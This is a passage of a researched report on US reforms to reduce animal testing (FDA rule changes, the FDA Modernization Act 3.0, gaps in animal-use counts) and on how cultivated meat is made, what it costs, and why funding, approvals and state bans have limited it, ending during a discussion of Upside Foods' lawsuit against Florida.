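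Meanwhile, Congress was working on the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, which would order the FDA to update its regulations. The Senate had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in December 2025 by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. The House passed its own version on 20 July 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) consists mostly of wording changes. It lists 21 provisions in which the FDA would have to replace "animal" with "nonclinical" in references to tests, data or studies, and it also covers any others that need changing for consistency. The FDA would have one year to make the changes, which would take effect as soon as it published them. The bill would also correct a mistake from 2022, when Congress added two different subsections to the same law and labelled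 both (z).

The bill has not become law. The two chambers passed different versions and must agree on one before it can go to the president. In early November 2026, *FDA Modernization Act*, a page by Beagle Freedom Project, which campaigns for the bill, still listed the House vote as the latest step. There has been no report since of a final Senate vote or a signature. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, as its predecessor did.

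On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a direct final rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations and adds a definition in line with the 2022 Act. Nexithon Technologies lists five affected parts of the regulations, including those on investigational drugs, applications to sell drugs, and biological products. The rules on medical devices stay the same because they did not prescribe animal tests, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026).

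Agencies use direct final rules for changes they expect nobody to oppose. The FDA published the final text together with an identical proposal and invited comments. If it receives a significant adverse comment, one that gives a serious reason why the rule would be inappropriate or would not work, it will withdraw the final text and take the proposal through the usual, slower procedure. The comment period closes on 7 December 2026, and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. On 5 December 2026, the old wording still applied, and it was too early to know whether a comment would stop the new one.

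The FDA said the rule does not prohibit animal studies, change the standard of evidence or impose new requirements. Rise for Animals adds that the agency does not expect the rule to change what developers already do. The group still wants the 3.0 bill, mainly because a later administration could reverse the rule.

A database that the FDA launched on the same day may have more practical effect than the new wording. It opened with 25 examples of NAMs in use, taken from the agency's public review documents. These are only a selection, although Medmarc treats them as a complete list of the times developers have used NAMs. Companies have submitted far more than 25 studies with the heart-cell assay alone.

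The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), the parent department of the FDA, NIH and CDC, announced the rule that day as part of a larger programme, in which Medmarc counts more than 20 initiatives. Under the programme, NIH (2026) awarded $88 million to ten construction projects in nine states to help develop NAMs. Many earlier awards from the same fund had paid for facilities to develop animal models. NIH also planned an automated laboratory for work on human organoids and began recruiting grant reviewers with expertise in human-based methods. This spending could be more durable than the policy statements, because a laboratory built for organoids will probably still be doing that work after a change of administration.

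### Are laboratories using fewer animals?

Nobody knows whether American laboratories have used fewer animals since 2022, because nobody counts most of them. This gap dates from the early 1970s, when the Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, left rats, mice and birds out of its regulations. The department agreed to reconsider in 2000 to settle a lawsuit by an animal-protection group. Research organisations objected to the cost and paperwork, and in 2002 Congress amended the Act to exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research.

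The available reports show no clear fall in the number of animals used. Carbone's starting figure for 2017–18 was 780,070 reported mammals, and Rise for Animals' tally for 2025, without the fish, is under 900,000 animals. The figures are not properly comparable, because Rise for Animals is a campaign group and its count may include animals that laboratories did not have to report. They are compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change.

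Estimates of the total differ too much to show whether fewer animals are used. Species Unite gives about 25 million animals a year, and *FDA Moderinzation Act 3.0* gives more than 12 million. The latter cites Carbone among its sources, although Carbone estimated 111.5 million for rats and mice alone. If Carbone is right, a 10% fall would spare about 11 million rodents a year, nearly as many as the lowest estimate for all laboratory animals, but no official figure would show it.

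NIH is in the same position with the research it funds. In September 2026 it asked the institutions it supports whether they could report each year how many live vertebrates they use. It was still asking about feasibility, cost and benefit, so annual figures will not be available soon. NIH was already funding a move away from animals, but it had no reliable way to tell whether this was reducing their use. It said that annual counts would help it measure progress.

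Most of the cited reductions in animal use are forecasts. Vázquez (2026) writes in *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes* that the federal measures could spare hundreds of primates and more than a million horseshoe crabs a year. American laboratories reported using about 70,000 primates a year around 2020, so sparing a few hundred would be a reduction of 1% or less. Companies draw the crabs' blood to test medicines for bacterial toxins, a method that itself replaced many of the rabbits once used in pyrogen tests. They return most of the crabs to the sea, although some die, so sparing a crab mainly means not catching and bleeding it.

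Vázquez also reports that NIH has closed its last in-house beagle laboratory. The closure ended work at one government site, but universities and companies can still use dogs.

Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to show that the new laws caused a fall in animal use. Use has also fallen in the European Union and Great Britain, which have their own laws, so a similar decline in the United States might have happened without the 2022 Act. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare tests that the reforms cover, such as long studies of antibodies in monkeys, with tests that they do not cover.

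The possible effect is also limited because laboratories use animals for more than drug-safety testing. Scientists breed many genetically altered animals, largely to study genes and disease. No change to FDA rules would directly affect a university that breeds mice for that purpose. NIH's funding decisions matter more there, but so far NIH has only encouraged other methods.

### Why developers may keep using animals

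A company rarely develops a drug for one country. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere coordinate their requirements through the International Council for Harmonisation, whose guidelines generally call for repeated-dose studies of an ordinary drug in two mammal species, one of them not a rodent. If one foreign regulator still wants a dog study, a company seeking approval there will use the dogs even if it leaves the study out of its American application. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, which reports on an expert paper about the roadmap's first year, names international harmonisation and scaling up the new methods as the two main challenges ahead. The experts viewed the roadmap favourably overall and thought it had already had an impact.

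Delay can also cost more than the animals. The FDA can put a proposed trial on hold if it finds the safety evidence inadequate, and the company may then have to run the animal study after all. Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2024 that each day of delay in bringing a drug to market costs about $500,000 in lost sales. At that rate, two weeks' delay costs about as much as all the monkeys in an expensive antibody programme, so a manager who sees even a modest chance of a hold has a reason to pay for the animals.

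Precedent strengthens this caution. Reviewers have decades of animal results to compare a new drug with, and companies know roughly how the FDA will interpret them. The first company to rely on a chip for a given purpose bears the risk that the FDA will not be persuaded, while later companies benefit if it is. Public examples like those in the FDA's database should reduce that problem by showing what reviewers have accepted, but twenty-five examples are still few for an industry that tests thousands of compounds for many kinds of harm.

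Many of those harms have no validated non-animal test. Emulate's liver-chip was still awaiting qualification in October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, and it covers only one organ. Rise for Animals objects that regulators require validation for new methods but never required it for animal tests. The objection is historically fair, but the practical response would be to check both kinds of test against human data. Dropping the requirement for new methods could let through tests that are worse than the ones they replace.

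Liability is a more speculative reason. If a volunteer dies in a trial, the company will have to defend its choice of tests, possibly in court, and the usual tests are easier to defend. There is little public evidence on how much this affects companies' decisions. The 2022 Act should help somewhat, since a company can now point to non-animal methods named in the law.

Some scientists do not want to replace animals yet. Roll Call reports that researchers have told lawmakers it is impossible to replicate their work with non-animal models. Many of them study diseases rather than test drugs for safety, so their argument counts against the broader promise to end animal experiments but not directly against the FDA's reforms.

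### Moral change or obsolescence?

The people behind these reforms give several reasons. In Ripon Advance's *Carter, Buchanan unveil bipartisan FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2025), Representative Buddy Carter, the main House sponsor, calls it inhumane to rely solely on animal testing when harmless and more predictive methods exist. He also promises less red tape and faster access to better drugs. Co-sponsor Vern Buchanan spoke mainly of patients and modern technology after the House vote, as reported in Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). Officials at the FDA and NIH likewise emphasise methods that better predict what happens in people.

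Politicians have good reason to offer every argument that might win a vote, so we cannot tell from these lists which motive mattered most. Carter's moral claim is still informative because it is conditional. On that view, relying on animals is wrong when a better method is available, but nothing follows about a test that has no substitute. Moral change would require giving up tests that still benefit people, and Carter does not ask for that.

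Some supporters go further. Senator Cory Booker, who led the 3.0 bill in the Senate, is a vegan and an animal-rights activist. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in 2025 that HHS was "deeply committed to ending animal experimentation" and called for an end to monkey imports. Roll Call also quotes Kathy Guillermo of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, who thinks many people in the administration arrived distrusting the status quo and so looked critically at animal research. Such distrust is a separate motive, because officials who distrust scientific institutions may cut animal research without caring much about animals or having a cheaper test to offer.

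The clearest evidence comes from cases in which people would have to give up a benefit to help animals. In its report on a 2026 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee asked NIH to look into alternatives. But it also called nonhuman primates and other animal models "indispensable" for evaluating new treatments, and encouraged NIH to keep funding studies that use them.

The bill would treat dogs and cats differently from other animals, forbidding NIH funding for research that could cause them pain, even under anaesthetic, unless there is no alternative. Nothing about cell assays makes dogs easier to replace than rats, so the distinction probably reflects how people feel about pets. This moral concern for two species might lead scientists to accept a more expensive or less convenient method, but the exception would let them continue research that they could do in no other way.

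Closing a laboratory before anyone can replace its work is more likely to reflect moral change than closing it afterward. The end of beagle research inside NIH and the planned end of monkey research at CDC may both be examples, depending on how much value officials thought the research had. Their departments also promote human-based methods as better science, and someone who believed the animal work was nearly useless would not think they were giving up much by stopping it.

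Obsolescence does not explain the record well either. Congress acted in 2022, when no substitute could do most of what an animal study does, and many developers still consider animal studies the safer commercial choice. If cost had been the only pressure, companies would probably have led the change and campaigners would have mattered less. Most likely, moral concern kept the subject in front of lawmakers, who then agreed to the changes that did not require anyone to give up a useful test. That would explain why a bill to change the wording of regulations passed the Senate without objection, while the House committee that wanted more alternatives also wanted to keep monkeys in research.

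## How is cultivated meat made, and could it become as cheap as slaughtered meat?

People kill hundreds of animals for food for every one they use in science, so a cheap substitute for meat could spare far more animals than any replacement for animal testing. One candidate is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in a tank. The Maastricht researcher Mark Post presented the first cultivated burger in 2013. It cost $325,000, according to Yaman's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*, an essay that draws on a few years inside the industry. Costs have fallen enormously since then, but it is unclear whether cultivated meat can reach price parity, the point at which a substitute costs the buyer no more than the product it replaces.

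### From an animal's cells to food

Production starts with tissue from a live animal, a carcass or an embryo. A technician uses enzymes to separate the cells and picks out one type, often the stem cells that repair muscle or the fibroblasts that build connective tissue. The technician then multiplies these cells and freezes them in hundreds of vials at −196°C. The Unjournal's *Workshop*, a background page for a 2026 expert meeting on costs, puts this stage at under 1% of the cost of large-scale production.

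Ordinary muscle stem cells stop dividing after about 50 to 80 doublings. Even 50 doublings would turn one cell weighing three billionths of a gram into 3.4 tonnes of cells, if none died. But a factory using them for years would have to keep collecting and checking new cells, so most companies use an immortalised line, whose cells can divide indefinitely. Some companies create these lines by editing genes, while others wait for a chance mutation, as the Australian company Vow did with fibroblasts from quail embryos.

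Most animal cells grow best attached to a surface, but companies select cells that can grow while floating, because floating cells can fill a whole tank. Workers move the cells through a series of vessels, each about ten times larger than the last. The cells live in growth medium, a liquid containing sugar, salts, vitamins and amino acids, the building blocks of protein. It usually also contains growth factors, proteins that signal the cells to divide. At harvest, a centrifuge or filter separates the cells from the liquid, leaving a wet paste.

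The paste has none of the texture of a steak. The Israeli company Aleph Farms starts turning its cells into muscle and fat while they are still in the tank, then mixes them into plant protein. The American company BlueNalu shapes its tuna with machines like those used for pasta and adds plant oils, according to AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*. Vow sells its quail as parfait and foie gras, which don't need a muscle texture. Few companies now try to grow a complete piece of tissue, and most cost estimates cover only the cells.

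### Where producers still need animals

The standard ingredient in growth medium used to be fetal bovine serum, which suppliers take from the fetuses of slaughtered pregnant cows. The serum accounted for over 60% of the medium's cost, according to *Chicken Embryo Extract Remodeling of Extracellular Matrix Sustains Self-Renewal and Differentiation*. Many research laboratories still use it, but commercial producers have largely moved away from it. Vow says its production medium has always been free of animal ingredients, and Aleph Farms says it switched in 2021. In a survey for *Towards Cost-Effective and Sustainable Media Formulations for Terrestrial and Aquatic Cellular Agriculture*, six of seven suppliers confirmed that they used no animal-derived ingredients.

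Producers still need animals for starter cells. One sample could in principle supply a factory indefinitely if it is used to create an immortalised line. Aleph Farms does not immortalise its cells, so it will occasionally need new ones, but very few animals could provide them.

### What sets the cost

The cost of medium per kilogram of meat is the number of litres used multiplied by the price per litre. The number of litres depends mainly on cell density, the weight of cells in each litre at harvest. A kilogram of cells takes 10 litres at a density of 100 grams per litre and about 33 litres at 30 grams per litre.

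Protein Report's *Breaking down the Good Food Institute's Essential 8 culture medium analysis* lists an earlier price of $378 per litre for a serum-free laboratory medium. In 2025, several companies announced prices of $0.20 per litre or less, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* from the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal products.

| Price of medium | 30 g of cells per litre | 100 g per litre | 200 g per litre |
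|---|---|---|---|
| $378 per litre | $12,600 per kg | $3,780 per kg | $1,890 per kg |
| $0.20 per litre | $6.67 per kg | $2.00 per kg | $1.00 per kg |

GFI attributes the fall to companies switching from pharmaceutical-grade to food-grade ingredients and removing or replacing expensive proteins. Believer Meats, for example, reached $0.63 per litre partly by replacing albumin, as *Exploring cost reduction strategies for serum free media development* describes.

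The price of medium per litre can mislead, because a company can make medium cheaper by diluting it and then need more litres to produce the same amount of meat. GFI's *Amino acid cost and supply chain analysis for cultivated meat* (2025) assumes that a kilogram of meat takes 200 to 650 grams of amino acids. If a producer uses only 10 litres of medium per kilogram of meat, each litre must contain at least 20 grams of amino acids. GFI found food-grade and feed-grade amino acids for as little as a tenth of the price in earlier estimates, and concluded that medium below $0.20 per litre is feasible.

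Medium can account for about half or more of variable operating costs, according to *MuSC cultivation for cultured meat production*, a 2026 review. Tanks and buildings are also expensive, mainly because animal cells are fragile and grow slowly. The most influential study of these limits, *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021), is a techno-economic analysis, an engineering model that estimates what a product would cost at a given scale. Humbird calculated how large and how crowded a tank of animal cells could be.

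The operator has to bubble oxygen through the tank and stir it, but strong bubbling or stirring damages animal cells because they have no tough outer wall. The cells also release ammonia, lactate and carbon dioxide, which slow their growth. Humbird calculated that with an ordinary cell line, ammonia would stop a batch at 7 grams of cells per litre, so each kilogram of cells would need 143 litres of tank. He therefore modelled an improved line that wastes less of its food and reaches 110 grams per litre. In tanks above 20,000 litres, carbon dioxide builds up and lowers this density. The cheapest tank size in the model was 50,000 litres, because in larger tanks the loss of density outweighed the savings on steel.

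Contamination adds to the cost because bacteria thrive in the same medium as animal cells and multiply much faster. In a 2024 industry survey cited by The Unjournal, companies lost 11.2% of their batches to microbes, and 19.5% at commercial scale. Commercial biopharmaceutical plants lose about 3.2%. If a company has paid in full for the 19.5% it throws away, each remaining kilogram costs 24% more. Clean rooms and sterile piping reduce these losses but make the factory more expensive.

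### The cost estimates compared

Open Philanthropy, which funds work on farm animal welfare, commissioned Humbird's analysis. Its main scenario is a $328 million plant with 24 tanks of 20,000 litres each, producing 6,800 tonnes of wet cells a year. Workers add nutrients as the cells grow and then harvest the whole tank, a method called fed-batch. The cells would cost $37 per kilogram, including $19 for sugar and amino acids, $12 for capital and $3 for growth factors.

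The $19 is the most disputed part. Nobody was making amino acids of the right purity on the necessary scale, so Humbird estimated their prices from a trend across existing products:

log₁₀ P = 3.65 − 0.563 × log₁₀ V

where P is dollars per kilogram and V is tonnes produced per year. An amino acid made at 1,000 tonnes a year would cost about $91 per kilogram, and one made at 10,000 tonnes about $25. Humbird also modelled a cheaper source, soy protein broken down by enzymes (a hydrolysate), at $2 per kilogram of amino acids. This lowered the total to $22. Humbird regarded $25 as the limit of affordability, and even that would mean at least $50 per kilogram in a supermarket.

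Suitable hydrolysates did not exist in 2021, and the evidence is still mixed. In the 2026 laboratory study *Highly Sustainable Plant and Yeast Hydrolysate-Based Alternative for Basal Medium*, cow muscle cells grew about as well in a medium based on soy and yeast as in a standard one. But the producer of the soy hydrolysate expects it to cost €40 per kilogram at scale, about twenty times Humbird's assumption. The medium also contained only an eighth of a gram of soy and yeast extract per litre, far too little to feed a tank dense with cells.

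Pasitka and colleagues (2024) based their model on measurements of chicken cells. The study came from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yaakov Nahmias, the founder of Believer Meats. The team used perfusion, in which fresh medium flows through the tank while a filter holds the cells back. Food Manufacture's *Cultivated meat 'breakthrough' addresses scalability challenges* (2024) reports that the culture ran for 20 days and reached 130 billion cells per litre, with a yield of 43% by weight. This cell density is more than twice what Humbird thought possible with perfusion. However, the cells took about 61 hours to double, whereas Humbird had assumed 24.

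Humbird found perfusion more expensive than fed-batch, at $51 per kilogram, because it needed 96 small tanks and about $31 million of filter membranes a year. Pasitka and colleagues used reusable filters that work with larger tanks. They estimated a cost of $6.20 per pound, or $13.67 per kilogram, for a hypothetical 50,000-litre plant, according to Green Queen's *Cultivated Chicken for $6 Per Pound?*. This appears to be the cost of a half-and-half blend with plant protein, since pure cells cost about $25 per kilogram in the same model. Medium made up about $14 of that $25. At $0.63 per litre, that is about 22 litres of medium per kilogram of cells, so even a tank densely packed with cells can use a lot of medium if the medium flows through continuously.

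The lowest recent estimates come from studies that companies commissioned. The engineering firm Eridia estimated for Aleph Farms that its meat would cost $6.45 per pound to produce in 5,000-litre tanks, according to Aleph Farms' *First of its kind independent TEA shows Aleph Cuts will reach 47%*. The company says further improvements could bring this down to $4.08. A study for Gourmey, a French company now called Parima, estimated $3.43 per pound, according to *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat*. GFI, which supports the industry, says both studies left out sensitive details and are hard to verify independently. Nobody published a new peer-reviewed cost model in 2025.

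SuperMeat, another Israeli company, had earlier estimated $13.40 per pound by scaling up results from a 10-litre set-up, according to AgFunderNews' *SuperMeat offers ‘glimpse into a future where cultivated meat can be produced’*. Such estimates can depend heavily on their assumptions. In an older analysis commissioned by GFI, Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021), of the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimated future costs. According to *Entomoculture*, their estimate fell from $149 to $5.66 per kilogram under more optimistic assumptions about cell density, cell size, the length of a production run and the price of proteins in the medium.

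| Analysis | Who commissioned or produced it | Main assumptions | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergeer and colleagues | GFI | Cautious, then optimistic inputs | $149, then $5.66 |
| Humbird, fed-batch | Open Philanthropy | 20,000-litre tanks, 110 g of cells per litre | $37, or $22 with cheap hydrolysate |
| Humbird, perfusion | Open Philanthropy | 2,000-litre tanks, 195 g per litre | $51 |
| Pasitka and colleagues | University team with Believer Meats' founder | Measured cell growth, medium at $0.63 per litre | About $25 for cells, $13.67 for an apparent blend |
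| SuperMeat | SuperMeat | 25,000-litre tanks | $29.50 |
| Aleph Farms | Aleph Farms | 5,000-litre tanks, cells not immortalised | $14.20 |
| Gourmey | Gourmey | Medium at about $0.20 per litre | $7.60 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Humbird priced pure cells, while Aleph Farms mixes its cells with plant protein, so a kilogram of its steak contains less than a kilogram of cells.

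### Which assumptions matter most

Changing Humbird's inputs one at a time shows roughly what separates pessimists from optimists. If amino acids cost a tenth of the original estimate, the total falls from $37 to about $20 per kilogram. Believer Meats spent $154 million on a plant meant to produce over 10,000 tons a year, about a third of Humbird's capital cost per tonne. If capital is also that cheap, the total falls to about $12. Pasitka and colleagues put growth factors at only $0.18 per kilogram, which lowers the total to about $9.

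A cost near $9 is therefore possible in theory, but only if all the assumptions hold in the same factory. Believer Meats closed before showing that its plant could produce close to 10,000 tons. The calculation also still relies on Humbird's improved cells, which double every day.

Some investors say companies have already reached this level. Lever VC, which has invested in several of them, reported in 2025 that leading companies were producing cells for $10 to $15 per kilogram, and some for less than $10. It said Humbird had been "spectacularly wrong". Humbird replied in AgFunderNews' *The death of cultivated meat has been greatly exaggerated* that prices per litre mean little without knowing how many litres are needed per kilogram, and asked for published evidence. Lever VC said it had checked these details but had agreed to keep them confidential.

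Lever VC may well be right that growth medium has become much cheaper than Humbird expected, since GFI's analysis of ingredient prices supports this. Lever VC's claim about cell density is weaker. It says that densities of 60 to 90 grams per litre exceed Humbird's limit, but that limit was for tanks supplied with ordinary air. Humbird's $37 estimate assumes oxygen-enriched gas and a density of 110 grams per litre, which is above Lever VC's range.

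There are also more general objections to Humbird's pessimism. GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* points out that the model covers only stirred tanks. Yaman adds that cells attached to a surface can grow much more densely than floating ones, and that cells can gain weight after they stop dividing, which Humbird did not count. Yaman also argues that it is easier to show with a model that a cheap process is possible than to show that none exists. This is fair, but a company still has to build the alternative and show that it works at scale.

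### Demonstrated production and the price of chicken

The largest working example is Vow's factory in Sydney, which has produced quail meat in a 20,000-litre tank, the size Humbird modelled. GFI says Vow can make up to the low hundreds of tons a year at this scale. At 10 kilograms per person a year, 300 tonnes would supply 30,000 people. Most companies still use tanks smaller than 1,000 litres.

Vow says its tank cost well under $1 million, about 80% less than an off-the-shelf equivalent. The saving is smaller compared with Humbird's estimate, which allowed about $1.5 million for an installed tank of this size. Cheaper tanks also reduce the total cost only slightly, because tanks account for about $4 of Humbird's $37 per kilogram. Vow has shown that a company can build and run a large tank cheaply, but it has not published a full cost per kilogram.

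Chicken is very hard to beat on price. Steven Finn, an investor in BlueNalu, told AgFunderNews that it costs "a dollar for a pound on a good day", or about $2.20 per kilogram. His figure was offhand, but even if chicken cost twice as much, Aleph Farms' estimate would still be more than three times higher. Aleph Farms instead compares its product with tenderloin and ribeye at $27 per kilogram wholesale. Price parity with expensive beef or bluefin tuna is much more plausible than with chicken. But chickens make up most of the land animals people kill, so cultivated steak could succeed commercially while sparing relatively few animals.

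### Is there a floor under the cost?

In 2026 Pablo Casares, a quantum-computing researcher, and Bruce Friedrich, the founder of GFI, discussed how cheap cultivated meat could become. Friedrich often points out that a chicken eats nine calories of feed for each calorie of meat. Casares thought protein was a better comparison, because a producer can supply calories with cheap sugar but still has to provide the amino acids that end up in the meat.

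Casares assumed that a chicken eats 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram it weighs. If the feed is 20% protein, it contains 400 grams of protein. A kilogram of live chicken yields about 650 grams of meat, which contains about 130 grams of protein, so the bird turns roughly a third of the protein it eats into meat. If cultured cells wasted no protein, they would need a third as much plant protein as the chicken, so Casares suggested a cost floor of around a third of the cost of chicken. Friedrich agreed, but said some scientists think recycling the medium could lower the floor further.

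The argument assumes that cells waste almost no amino acids. By Casares's figures, a chicken needs about 615 grams of feed protein per kilogram of meat. GFI's range for cultivated meat is 200 to 650 grams, so only cells near the bottom of the range would have the full advantage. Cells at the top would need slightly more protein than a chicken.

It also assumes that amino acids for cells cost no more than the protein in chicken feed. A chicken can digest soybean meal itself, but a factory has to break the meal down before cells can use it. At Humbird's prices, protein in soybean meal costs about $0.69 per kilogram, compared with $2 for amino acids from a cheap hydrolysate. The chicken's 615 grams of protein would cost $0.42 and the cells' 200 grams of amino acids $0.40, so processing would cancel almost all of the cells' advantage.

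Feed is only part of the cost of either product. The cost floor leaves out the tanks, labour, energy and sterile conditions that make up much of the cost in Humbird's model. A third of the price of chicken would be about $0.73 per kilogram, while Casares considered $25 per kilogram achievable for cultivated cells. The supply of protein does not rule out cultivated meat cheaper than chicken, but this argument gives little reason to expect it.

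### Has AI lowered these costs?

There is little evidence so far that AI has made cultivated meat cheaper. Gourmey is working with the biotechnology company DeepLife on a "digital twin" of its cells, a computer model that can test thousands of recipes for medium before anyone tries them in a laboratory. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* describes this project alongside Gourmey's $0.20 medium, but the saving may have come from removing proteins rather than from AI. Gourmey says its medium contains no proteins, and GFI gives their removal as one of the main reasons for falling prices across the industry.

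GFI also lists an Australian partnership on machine learning and two grants for open AI tools, but reports no measured savings from them. Orbillion Bio, an American beef company, says its computer models correctly predicted how cells would behave in a 200-litre tank. Such models could help a company avoid expensive failed trials, though Orbillion gives no figure for the savings. *Feeding the Future*, a review from July 2026, describes AI-assisted process optimisation as still in early demonstrations.

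AI could still help a great deal in finding better cell lines and cheaper recipes, because there are too many combinations to test by hand. Companies would then have to confirm the results with living cells, which take a day or more to double, and in tanks large enough to show whether the savings persist at scale.

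## Why has cultivated meat not replaced slaughtered meat so far?

Cultivated meat is still expensive to make, but most people have never been able to buy it at any price. Early in 2026, Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Outlook* reported that 12 active companies had some form of permission to sell it, several of them only as pet food. Singapore has since approved Aleph Farms' steak, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*. BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026) reports that Ivy Farm has since been allowed to supply beef for British pets.

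| Market | Companies with permission to sell | Who may eat it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Good Meat, Upside Foods, Wildtype, Mission Barns | People |
| Singapore | Good Meat, Vow, Parima, Aleph Farms | People |
| Singapore | Friends & Family Pet Food | Pets |
| Australia and New Zealand | Vow | People |
| Israel | Aleph Farms | People |
| United Kingdom | Meatly, Ivy Farm | Pets |
| European Union | Bene Meat, BioCraft, Umami Bioworks | Pets, as an ingredient |

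Permission to sell does not mean the meat is on sale. Aleph Farms, for example, plans to reach restaurants in Singapore in 2027.

In November 2026 Upside Foods began supplying chicken to restaurants, company campuses and university dining halls in California. Framtiden's *UPSIDE Foodsが米国で2度目の認可を得て培養鶏肉を発売、レストランや食堂での提供がスタート* (2026) reports that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture had cleared this second version of the company's product. Ataman's *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (2026) reports the company's claims that its 20,000-litre tanks can make more than a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year and that caterers pay about as much as they would for premium organic chicken. That price may not cover the cost of production, and the product is a blend with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil.

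Vow can make a few hundred tonnes a year in Sydney, which brings the two companies' combined capacity to perhaps 750 tonnes a year. The world produces more than 350 million tonnes of meat a year, so it takes little more than a minute to produce what both companies could make in a year.

### How the money ran out

Companies need a lot of money to grow from that size, and investors have mostly stopped providing it. AgFunderNews reports that investment peaked at $989 million in 2021, then fell to $807 million in 2022, $177 million in 2023 and $55 million in 2024, before recovering slightly to $82.6 million in 2025.

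Other counts are higher. Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, cites GFI's total of over $2.5 billion for 2021 to 2023, whereas AgFunder's figures for those years add up to $1.97 billion. Green Queen gives $1.8 billion for 2021 alone and $74 million for 2025.

Private companies often do not disclose what they raise, so each organisation has to compile its own list and decide what to include. Some might include CellRev, a British firm that developed additives for growing cells but never made meat, and others might not. Organisations may also date investments differently. Part of the $29 million that Aleph Farms secured in 2025 came from an agreement under which investors pay first and receive shares later, so that money could be recorded in the year investors pay or the year they receive the shares. Such choices probably explain much of the gap between AgFunder's and GFI's figures.

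Investment fell by 92% between 2021 and 2025 according to AgFunder, and by 96% according to Green Queen. It is unclear whether the decline has ended, because AgFunder's figures reached their recent low in 2024, while Green Queen's were still falling in 2025.

### Believer Meats

Believer Meats got further than almost all its competitors. It began in Israel in 2018 as Future Meat Technologies and later moved to the United States. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat's casualties* reports that it was the first foreign company to win American approval for a cultivated meat product and set up a factory in North Carolina that could produce 12,000 tonnes of chicken a year. That is about 26 times the capacity Upside now claims.

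The company closed in late 2025 without giving an official reason. It reportedly searched for money at the last minute before mass layoffs. Regulators had approved the chicken and most states allowed its sale, so neither a lack of approval nor state bans can be the main explanation. The factory may have failed to work as planned, the chicken may have cost too much, or buyers may not have wanted it. There is too little public evidence to tell which of these explains the closure.

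Approval did not solve the company's financial problem. Steven Finn, the BlueNalu investor, told AgFunderNews that approvals "are no longer fundable milestones" and that investors now want to see a product succeed in the market. But companies need a large factory to prove that they can sell meat cheaply, and they need that proof to raise money for the factory.

Upside later bid $50 million for Believer's plant, about a third of the $154 million Believer had spent on it. A buyer at that price would have much lower capital costs than Believer did, so the failed company's investors may end up subsidising a competitor.

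Meatable, SCiFi Foods and Upstream Foods also closed in 2024 or 2025 because they could not raise enough capital. None had regulatory approval. Young companies that fail usually do so because they run out of money, so a lack of capital does not explain why investors lost interest.

Even if Believer had succeeded, its output would have been small compared with the meat industry's. Supplying 1% of the world's meat would take about 290 factories the size of Believer's. If each cost as much to build as Believer's did, the total would be about $45 billion, roughly 20 times all the investment AgFunder recorded in the sector between 2021 and 2025.

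### Who banned it, and why

In May 2024, Florida's governor signed the first statewide ban on cultivated meat in the United States. Alabama followed within days, and Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas passed bans in 2025, although those in Indiana and Texas last only two years. Italy had banned production and sale in 2023, even though no company could legally sell cultivated meat for human consumption anywhere in the European Union at the time. That was still the case in September 2026, according to *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (Friedrich, 2026).

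Anyone who makes or sells cultivated meat in Florida commits a misdemeanour, and a restaurant that serves it can lose its permit. Governor DeSantis gave an economic reason for the ban, saying "We will save our beef" when he signed it (Reason, *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit That Claims Florida's Ban on Lab-Grown*). Wilton Simpson, the state's agriculture commissioner, also spoke of protecting farmers and their traditions. The Institute for Justice (2025) says agricultural interests lobbied for the bans. The institute is hardly neutral, since its lawyers represent Upside, but the politicians' statements are consistent with its claim.

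Supporters of the ban also argued that the products were unsafe. Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge* (2026) quotes Simpson calling them "untested, synthetic". "Untested" is misleading for Upside's chicken, since the FDA had reviewed its safety and told the company it had no questions. A fairer objection is that nobody has yet eaten cultivated meat for decades. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still lists safety, halal status and consumer trust among the main obstacles to wide adoption.

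Some of the people the bans were supposed to protect did not want them. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out Against* (Scott-Reid, 2025) describes ranchers as unlikely allies of the cultivated meat industry. Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the world's largest meat companies, had invested in cultivated meat, according to Flynn. Companies that sell every kind of meat can profit from the substitute, unlike ranchers who own only cattle.

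### The Florida case

Upside sued Florida in 2024. Part of its case relied on preemption, the principle that a state law has no force if it conflicts with federal law. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 sets national standards for poultry and prevents states from adding their own requirements for the ingredients of poultry products or for the premises, facilities and operations of inspected plants. Upside argued that Florida had in effect outlawed both an ingredient (cultivated cells) and a method of production.

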